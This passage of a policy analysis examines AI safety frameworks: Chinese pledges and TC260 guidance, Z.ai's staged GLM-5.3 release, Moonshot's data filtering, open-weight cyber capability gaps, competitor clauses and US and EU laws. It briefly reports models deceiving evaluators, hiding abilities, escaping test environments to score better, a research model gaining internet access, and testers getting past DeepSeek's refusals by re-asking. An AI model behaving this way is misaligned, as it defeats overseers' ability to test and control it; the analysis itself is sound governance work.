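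The two texts have much in common, including some identical wording. In both, companies promise to attack their own models to find severe threats, disclose what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal bodies responsible for safety. Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The Chinese companies promised more than the Seoul signatories on the security of data and critical infrastructure. They also included a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which matters for companies that give away their best models.

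The main omission from the Chinese commitments is red lines. The commitments do not focus on thresholds or on what a company will do when a model reaches one, so they leave out the parts of the Seoul promise that could stop a release. A company could comply fully without deciding in advance which models it would refuse to release.

Singer suggests that after cracking down on technology companies during the pandemic, the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, and red lines may have seemed too restrictive. Another possible reason is that Chinese companies think the state should decide how much risk is tolerable. There is little direct evidence for either explanation.

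The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the pledge, and an industry alliance that the ministry guides led the work. Singer thinks this state involvement gives the promises extra weight, and notes that the alliance's work has foreshadowed regulation before. Its recommendations and an industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But state involvement also means that sixteen new companies joined at the same time, in an exercise with official backing. As with the signatures in Seoul, this is poor evidence that companies were copying one another.

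### National guidance and state approval

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the closest thing China has to a national safety framework. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, and released it in September, after earlier versions in 2024 and 2025.

Version 3.0 covers several dangers that also appear in Western companies' frameworks. TC260 warns of models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It mentions cases in which models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to score better. It also points out that anyone can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. TC260 grades a risk by how intelligent the system is, how widely people use it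 and in what setting. On catastrophic risks, it calls for active research into guidelines that everyone could accept, which implies that China does not yet have them.

The document is guidance that companies do not have to follow. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. He also expected companies that follow it to win more trust from users. This resembles Finnemore and Sikkink's idea that actors conform to gain legitimacy, except that a government committee sets the standard, which does not include the limits companies set for themselves.

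In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a researcher at a state institute that helped write the guidance said the aim was to combine companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. An official from the internet regulator's data centre admitted in the same report that regular professional testing of models' safeguards was still missing.

The regulator has written few new binding rules for frontier models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator became cautious after issuing its generative AI rules and now keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that a 2025 revision of existing law created no new obligations for AI developers, and that TC260's emergency response guidelines did not explicitly address frontier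 risks.

The government's control is firmest when a company launches a service. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. A 2024 TC260 standard sets numerical tests, such as requiring a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a bank of questions that it should not answer. Most of these tests concern illegal or politically sensitive content. The measures exempt developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China, so they are a weak check on a company that posts a model's weights for download.

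The state could restrict those downloads too, but has so far allowed the open release of the strongest models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Officials met AI companies in July 2026 to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). China had new export controls on AI by late October, but Concordia AI expected open-weight releases to continue.

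Political attention to severe risks is growing. President Xi Jinping used the phrase "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies this as his first known reference to that risk from AI in particular, but is cautious about whether he meant what safety researchers mean by it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank had recently ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

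### Whether a company framework would be redundant

A Chinese developer could argue that it has no need to write its own framework. The regulator can inspect its work, measure it against Framework 3.0 and refuse to register its service. A government that can block a launch can constrain a company far more than a document the company can rewrite at will. xAI, for example, soon broke its own limit on lying. The Seoul text gives this argument some support, since it lets companies share sensitive details with officials instead of the public.

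The argument is right that the government can stop a launch. But no one outside the government, and perhaps no one inside it, can learn from these controls what result would lead Z.ai or DeepSeek to hold a model back. Framework 3.0 is a single document for the whole country. Registration depends largely on content tests, and a model could pass them all while being very good at breaking into computer systems.

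State-backed testing comes closer, because it produces results for particular models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It classed one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. But CAICT anonymizes most of the results it reports, so customers often can't tell which company's model did badly. A rating after the fact also doesn't commit a company to any particular action if its model scores "high".

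Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming. She said it relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on "timely reporting to the government". If so, the regulator depends on companies to decide what is dangerous enough to report, so a written threshold would be useful to the regulator as well as to the public.

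The timing also counts against the redundancy argument. The registration rules were already in force when Zhipu signed in Seoul, and the domestic pledge was two months old when MiniMax and 01.AI signed. All three knew what Chinese law and their own industry required, and still promised a public framework. The argument is stronger for DeepSeek and the other non-signatories, which never said they would publish one.

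### Z.ai's answers to the Future of Life Institute

In July 2025, Z.ai, then still named Zhipu, said in a Future of Life Institute survey that it had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. OpenAI and xAI chose the same answer. The survey also offered the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

Zhipu's claim is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, since neither METR's list nor the institute's own 2026 index includes a safety framework from the company. Zhipu may have meant the domestic commitments or an internal document, or it may have read the question loosely. Without a public text, its answer can't count as adoption.

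Even so, Zhipu's answer is some of the best evidence that the Seoul norm has influence in China. A company that felt no expectation to publish a framework would have had no reason to say it had done so when it could have answered "not yet". But Zhipu was replying to an American nonprofit, so the expectation may come only from abroad.

Its other answers suggest a company that had made some preparations and preferred to discuss them with officials:

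- Zhipu said it had a written policy to notify a regulator if a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI and xAI both said they had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company.
- It said it had trained its latest model on dangerous tasks in at least three areas, including biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, to see how harmful it could become. OpenAI and xAI had not done this. The test is especially relevant to open-weight models, which outsiders can retrain in the same way.
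- It reported a formal emergency plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and set points of contact with government agencies.
- It had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control, but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level.
- It declined to describe its technical safety teams, calling the matter confidential.

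These are Zhipu's own statements, and outsiders cannot check most of them. If the first is accurate, the company has a threshold and must report when a model crosses it, which is much of what the Seoul text calls for. But only the regulator would learn of the crossing. Zhipu's reason for keeping its plan private also contradicts the purpose of a safety framework, which is to state the limits before a model reaches them.

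### The framework from Shanghai

The usual counts leave out one detailed Chinese framework for severe risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that builds its own models, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning. These lines create three zones. A developer can deploy a model in the green zone as usual, with monitoring. In the yellow zone it needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model, and in the red zone it should suspend development or deployment. The December 2024 commitments lack this structure, which matches the Seoul text more closely than several of the twelve company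 frameworks do.

In an accompanying technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's researchers used the method to test recent Chinese and American models in seven areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were in it for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

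Those results are now old. Concordia AI also runs a risk monitor that tests leading models over time. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the monitor, it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

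Whether the Shanghai framework counts as adoption depends on whose behaviour it governs. It sets out protocols for developers of general-purpose AI, so it is closer to METR's template than to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. No large Chinese company has publicly agreed to stop at its red lines, and there was no automatic response when models crossed the monitor's threshold in August. METR is therefore right to leave it out of a list of developers' own policies. Counting the laboratory as an adopter would raise the combined share from 12 of 22 (55 percent) to 13 of 23 (57 percent).

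Since July 2025, Chinese developers have been able to adapt this framework, which comes from a state-backed Chinese institute and includes thresholds and worked tests. Neither a lack of local expertise nor an official taboo on red lines can therefore explain the missing company documents.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai said it had trained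 the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

Z.ai was partly responsible for the danger. Axios reports that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, describes the model card as remarkably open. In it, Z.ai acknowledged that the model's cyber capabilities had developed faster than expected, most of all in the later stages of an attack. On ExploitBench, a test of turning real flaws into working exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, up from 24.4 percent for the previous model.

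Z.ai also reported security flaws to the state. 吕 (2026) writes in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* that Z.ai and more than ten security teams had used its models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects and had begun submitting them to China's national vulnerability databases. Such disclosure helps defenders and fits the pattern in Z.ai's survey answers.

The weights came out on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes the two weeks as extra time for a comprehensive safety evaluation. The licence requires a further security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to sell access to the model. That condition is based on a customer's size rather than the danger of its plans, and a criminal group would ignore it. Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

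Like Mistral with Large 4, Z.ai published no stopping rule. It fixed the length of the delay at the outset and did not say what finding would have extended it or cancelled the release.

### Moonshot's training data

Moonshot acted earlier in the process, removing material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November.

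The method suits an open-weight model better than refusals do, because someone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing with fairly little effort but has to get missing knowledge from elsewhere. Moonshot also accepted a measurable loss of performance, even though its rivals advertise their scores. Z.ai, by contrast, had trained for the skill and then added safeguards.

Still, 81 percent is a high score for a model that anyone can download. Moonshot did not publish what score it would have considered too high, so nobody can tell whether it aimed for 81 percent or accepted the result.

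### The same norm or a different one

In both cases the company identified a severe risk, made a sacrifice to address it and told the public why. Some published frameworks have not visibly led to as much mitigation or openness. It would be a mistake to rank Moonshot below a company with a thin framework simply because Moonshot has no framework document.

As in the land-mine case, the companies' public explanations are also evidence of a norm. Z.ai evidently thought it should explain why it was holding back weights and offer some reassurance when releasing them. But it was responding to an expectation about the release of a model with strong hacking skills, and it did not explain why its Seoul promise was still unfulfilled two years later.

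The norm visible in China therefore differs from the one in the Seoul text. A responsible developer there tests a risky model, reports to the authorities, adds safeguards and explains an unusual release, but it does not have to publish the point at which it would stop. The two norms overlap on mitigation, and the borrowed wording of the December 2024 pledge suggests that Western companies have had some influence on Chinese ones. They overlap least on thresholds, the part of the Seoul text that lets outsiders hold a company to its commitments.

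These are only two examples, from two companies, and both concern cyberattacks, where a developer can easily measure the danger and can also sell the skill to defenders. Similar restraint over biological weapons or loss of control would be stronger evidence that the substance of the norm is spreading. It would also be stronger evidence if a Chinese developer announced, before testing its next model, which result would lead it to keep the weights private.

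## Whether the aim can be met without the holdouts

Safety frameworks can reduce the risks from the adopters' own models whatever the holdouts do. They cannot keep strong hacking tools away from criminals for long, because Z.ai and Moonshot have no published framework, trail the leaders by only months, and let anyone download their models. The holdouts also matter indirectly, because some adopters' pledges to hold back depend on what rivals do.

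### Two versions of the aim

A state was critical to the land-mine ban mainly if the ban would fail to achieve its aim without that state. Applying that test to AI developers requires deciding what safety frameworks are meant to achieve.

The narrower aim is for each developer to manage the severe risks of its own models. The Seoul text fits this reading, since each commitment concerns a company's own models. No holdout is critical to this aim, because OpenAI, for example, can test and protect its models equally well whether or not DeepSeek does the same.

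The wider aim is that nobody releases a model with unmanaged severe risks, so one holdout with a dangerous enough model can defeat it. A hospital that loses its records to ransomware suffers the same harm whether or not the company that made the attacker's model had promised anything about safety.

The harm a holdout does to the wider aim depends on the kind of risk. If ten developers have equally capable models and nine refuse to help attackers, the attackers will use the tenth, and the nine refusals achieve little. With accidents, suppose each of the ten models has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster by itself, so that the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6 percent. If nine developers halve their risk and the tenth does nothing, that chance still falls to about 5.4 percent. A holdout can therefore cancel most of the benefit of frameworks against misuse, but much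 less of the benefit against models that escape their developers' control.

### Months behind the leaders

The best models from holdouts trail the leaders by about four to ten months, depending on the test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them on hacking skills in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. On 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

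Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap in October. According to its *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 matched the cyber skills of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. From January to May, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months in general ability. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

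Some of this variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Public tests may overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can train for questions they have seen. Because their methods differ, comparing AISI's July figure with Epoch AI's October figure also doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

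AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix flaws before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. A longer gap makes a holdout matter less, but even a ten-month gap only postpones the problem.

### What the holdouts' models can do

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company released the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's results on the same test. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, between GLM-5.2 and the later GLM-5.3. It never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 of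 the 41 flaws.

The two institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the result shows a danger to small, badly protected organisations more than to a bank.

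Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix and work backwards to the flaw. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. For flaws of this kind, defenders have the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, rather than the several months by which open models trail closed ones.

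### Why open weights matter so much

A developer that has released a model's weights can no longer monitor its use or ban attackers, and users can often train away its refusals. AISI's testers hardly needed to do this, because DeepSeek V4 Pro refused tasks only occasionally and they got past its refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations either.

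The gap in months reflects the models' full ability, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for their tests. Ordinary users get those models with the safeguards on, so an attacker has to choose between an open model that will help and a stronger closed one that may refuse. For some attacks, the open model could be the most capable one that an attacker can use, even though it trails by half a year.

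AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, and so may not mind if most of them fail.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders get the same tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos is probably right about organisations that are slow to install updates, and the Firefox result supports him. Delangue's argument is stronger for well-staffed technology companies.

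### Which holdouts are critical

| Holdout | Gap to the leaders | Weights | Evidence of dangerous capability | Critical to preventing misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 6 to 7 months on cyber | Open | Working attacks on Firefox | Yes |
| Moonshot | Far behind the leaders on cyber in July | Open | Completed a simulated network attack | Yes |
| DeepSeek | About 5 to 8 months, depending on the test | Open | Weaker than GLM-5.2 but far cheaper | Probably |
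| Mistral | Level with the best open models overall | Open | High score on reproducing and patching flaws, by its own tests | Probably |

IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute are probably not critical, since none of them appears to have a model near the frontier. Alibaba and MiniMax are harder to judge. AISI did not include a model from either company among its candidates for the most cyber-capable open model.

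Most of the eight Seoul signatories without a framework matter little to the wider aim, and two of the companies that matter most, Moonshot and DeepSeek, never signed. A campaign to get every signatory to publish would increase the number of signatories with frameworks but leave much of the danger in place.

The evidence in the table is almost entirely about hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. A holdout could be critical for cyberattacks but far from critical for biological weapons, or the reverse.

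Publishing a framework would not by itself solve the problem either. If Z.ai published a thin framework and kept releasing weights as before, it would no longer be a holdout, but no one would be safer.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards or its pledge to pause if rivals do not adopt similar measures. These clauses connect the two aims because they let a holdout's conduct affect how adopters manage their own models.

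Anthropic's policy has always depended partly on what other developers do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how this dependence grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Before version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic promised strong safeguards that it might lower if others did not match them. It now promises more modest ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

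The details are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July. Anthropic says of its recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
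- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development. Below that level, Anthropic has kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what its rivals do. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

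Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, has a narrower clause. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other companies' releases already pose, but only if it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of the other companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these terms may have changed.

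The evidence for formal clauses at the other two companies is thinner. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework (17 April 2026) allows an external release only after an internal body finds "the residual risk to be acceptable". The institute's reviewers judged that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. They also found that Meta had backslid on its pledge in version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework (7 April 2026). They said one condition applied to all the developers, that "strict application is not required when competitors do not ...".

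In July 2026 the institute found, based on changes like these, that all four had weakened their pause pledges. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board". Axios notes that several panel members are prominent advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI, so they may judge a lost pledge more harshly than others would. Williams and Freund, for example, regretted the change but already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

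### Whether the holdouts caused the retreat

In their explanations, the companies cite competition in general more than the holdouts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns. Anthropic's closest competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both have frameworks. Anthropic also weakened its pledge before the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, had occurred. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

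Holdouts matter more to proposals for a joint pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. These offers all depend on several well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. A Chinese developer without a framework could therefore block a pause by refusing to join.

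Holdouts can also raise the cost of safety for everyone else. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models protect their weights against the strongest plausible thieves who are outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to guard against one another, but each capable company or state that stays outside makes the required security more expensive.

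### Two adopters and one holdout

A simplified example shows when one developer's refusal can release the others from their promises. Suppose two developers adopt a safety framework and a third refuses. The two adopters reach a dangerous capability in January and need four months to build strong safeguards. Each has promised to wait until its safeguards are ready, unless a rival without strong safeguards has a comparable model or will have one soon. "Soon" here means within four months, though Anthropic's policy gives no number.

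| The holdout's position | The adopters' pledges | Models released without strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months behind | Hold | One, in October |
| Two months behind | Lapse | Up to three, by March |
| Two months behind, but proves that it has strong safeguards | Hold | None |
| Two months behind, and the adopters have no competitor clause | Hold | One, in March |

When the holdout is nine months behind, each adopter has only the other to consider. Both wait until May and release protected models, and the public has nine months before the holdout's unprotected model arrives. When the holdout is two months behind, the pledges lapse in January, before the holdout has released anything, because the clause covers expected releases. The two adopters may then release unprotected models immediately.

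A competitor clause permits a release but does not require one, so "up to three" is the worst case. OpenAI's clause is also stricter than the one in the example, because it depends on risks from models that others have already deployed, and OpenAI would still need better safeguards than the holdout's.

In the third row, the holdout keeps the pledges in force without publishing a framework, but it has to give its rivals convincing evidence, so private precautions are not enough. Z.ai, for example, has kept its plan for controlling very advanced AI private. If a company in Z.ai's position came close to a highly capable model, Anthropic might lack the strong evidence its pledge requires, even if the company's plan were excellent. This is the best argument that the missing documents matter as well as the missing safeguards.

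The actual gap of four to ten months falls between the first two rows. The holdouts have come closest in hacking, where Anthropic's clause hardly applies. Version 3.0 of its main policy removed the references to cyber operations, so that policy contains no pause pledge on hacking from which the holdouts could release Anthropic.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 resembles the first row. It restricted work on Astra in August although Kimi K3 was already downloadable. Kimi K3 was far weaker than the best American models, so its release did not make OpenAI's caution pointless. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The new monitoring that followed adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company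 also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

An adopter will therefore sometimes hold back alone. But these pauses were short, and on 30 November OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the reasoning: a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and OpenAI's own pause hurt it competitively.

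### The case for succeeding without the holdouts

The land-mine ban spread without the United States, China or Russia. By analogy, safety frameworks could become normal and useful even if a few powerful developers stayed out.

Part of this argument is strong. At any moment the most capable models belong to adopters, so frameworks cover the systems most likely to be the first to show a new danger. If the greatest risk is that a very advanced model escapes control inside the company that built it, the leading companies' caution protects everyone, at least until the holdouts catch up.

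Adopters also shape what others expect. Gallagher points out that lawmakers in California and New York based their requirements on the companies' voluntary frameworks. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, and Williams and Freund hope other companies will make the same promise. Outside expectations seem to influence at least one critical holdout, since Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey again in 2026, though answering a survey is far easier than delaying a model.

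The analogy with landmines is weakest on misuse. A country that stops laying mines leaves fewer mines in the ground whatever its neighbours do, but a developer that refuses to help criminals reduces the harm only if they can't get similar help elsewhere. Open weights make this worse, because anyone can copy a model at almost no cost, whereas a state has to make or buy each mine.

The holdouts' products also compete with the adopters' for customers. On tasks both models could solve reliably, AISI found GLM-5.2 about two and a half times cheaper than Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. Customers who care about price and not about severe risks have good reason to switch. American policy may add to the holdouts' advantage, since The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House review of cyber risks covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones so far.

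So far, though, the holdouts have taken little of the adopters' business. CAISI (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Early in 2026, Anthropic was reportedly approaching an annual revenue rate of $20 billion, nearly two hundred times as much. Investors expect Z.ai to grow, since its market value rose from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in July. But for now, the commercial pressure adopters describe must come mostly from one another. Even if every holdout published a framework, that pressure and most of the reasons for weakening the pause pledges would remain.

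## Whether peers or laws moved the later adopters

Most of the later adopters published their frameworks around the time of a summit, when no law required them. Laws in Europe and the United States have influenced the revisions since August 2025, but no company is known to have published its first framework because of one. The laws also barely apply to the holdouts whose models matter most.

### Summits, an industry body and public rankings

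The summits gave companies a date to work toward and an audience for their frameworks. Naver published its first framework four weeks after signing in Seoul, and Google DeepMind revised its own six days before the Paris summit. Neither company was legally required to do so. These are among the clearest cases of non-legal pressure, although much of it came from governments rather than other developers.

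That audience soon shrank. Companies' frameworks were a side event at the Paris summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British security think tank RUSI, describes presentations that participants hastily organised in hotels around the city. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, international meetings have shifted from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. New frameworks stopped appearing at about the same time, which suggests that companies had been responding to the hosts more than to one another. But the deadline had also just passed, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

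The Frontier Model Forum is a more direct channel between peers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to share safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six have published frameworks, compared with six of the other fourteen Seoul signatories. Membership may have encouraged them, but the Forum sought companies with a strong commitment to safety, so its members were more likely to publish anyway. Microsoft, a founder, still took about a year and a half to publish, which suggests that membership was not enough without a deadline.

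Public trackers and rankings, such as METR's list and the Future of Life Institute's index, let outsiders see which companies have fallen behind. No company has clearly published or revised a framework because of one. Mistral responded to its failing grade by defending open models and still did not publish a framework.

xAI comes closest. Critics pointed out in May 2025 that it had missed its own deadline for a final framework, and it published one on 20 August. But on 31 July, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports, xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of a European code of practice. The legal duties behind that chapter began on 2 August, 18 days before the framework came out. Either the criticism or the law could have moved the company.

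Law may have influenced even the February 2025 rush. The European Union had passed its AI Act the year before, and experts had been drafting the code since the autumn. A company with European customers could expect to need a framework by August, so publishing one for the Paris summit took little extra work. Naver and Magic are better evidence of voluntary adoption, because they published in 2024 and probably had less reason to prepare for European rules.

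### What the four laws require

The AI Act is binding, but following the code is only one way to comply with it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Act is vague about what developers of the most advanced models must do, and that the code fills in the details. European regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the Act.

The Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The New York law requires large developers to implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks, according to Davis Polk (2026), another law firm. The Illinois penalties in the table come from Latham & Watkins (2026).

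| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California |
| What they must write | Risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts and assigned responsibilities | Thresholds, safeguards, security and governance | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus a yearly outside audit |
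| Must it be public? | A summary, and only if necessary | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| When it applies | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

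The American penalties are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a level Anthropic was reportedly approaching in early 2026, a $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of revenue. The European maximum would be $600 million.

The American laws matter more for making a company accountable for what it says. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and prohibits materially false statements about its compliance. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That would address Stelling and colleagues' complaint that companies had weakened commitments without clear reasons.

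The yearly audit must be done by an auditor with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements. An auditor could therefore give an outside opinion on a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, though probably months after the release. CSIS found that lawmakers had removed similar audit or evaluation duties from the California and New York bills before they became law.

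None of this obliges a company to say when it would stop. The Illinois law lists ten topics for a framework, including thresholds and a review of safeguards before release, but the list does not include the result that would prevent a release. The European code is much closer to the Seoul pledge. According to *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, signatories will proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, though they still decide what is acceptable. The strongest part of the Seoul pledge has therefore entered European law but is missing from the American template. The American template requires publication, while the public may never see how a company applies the European commitment.

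### Owing a framework without publishing it

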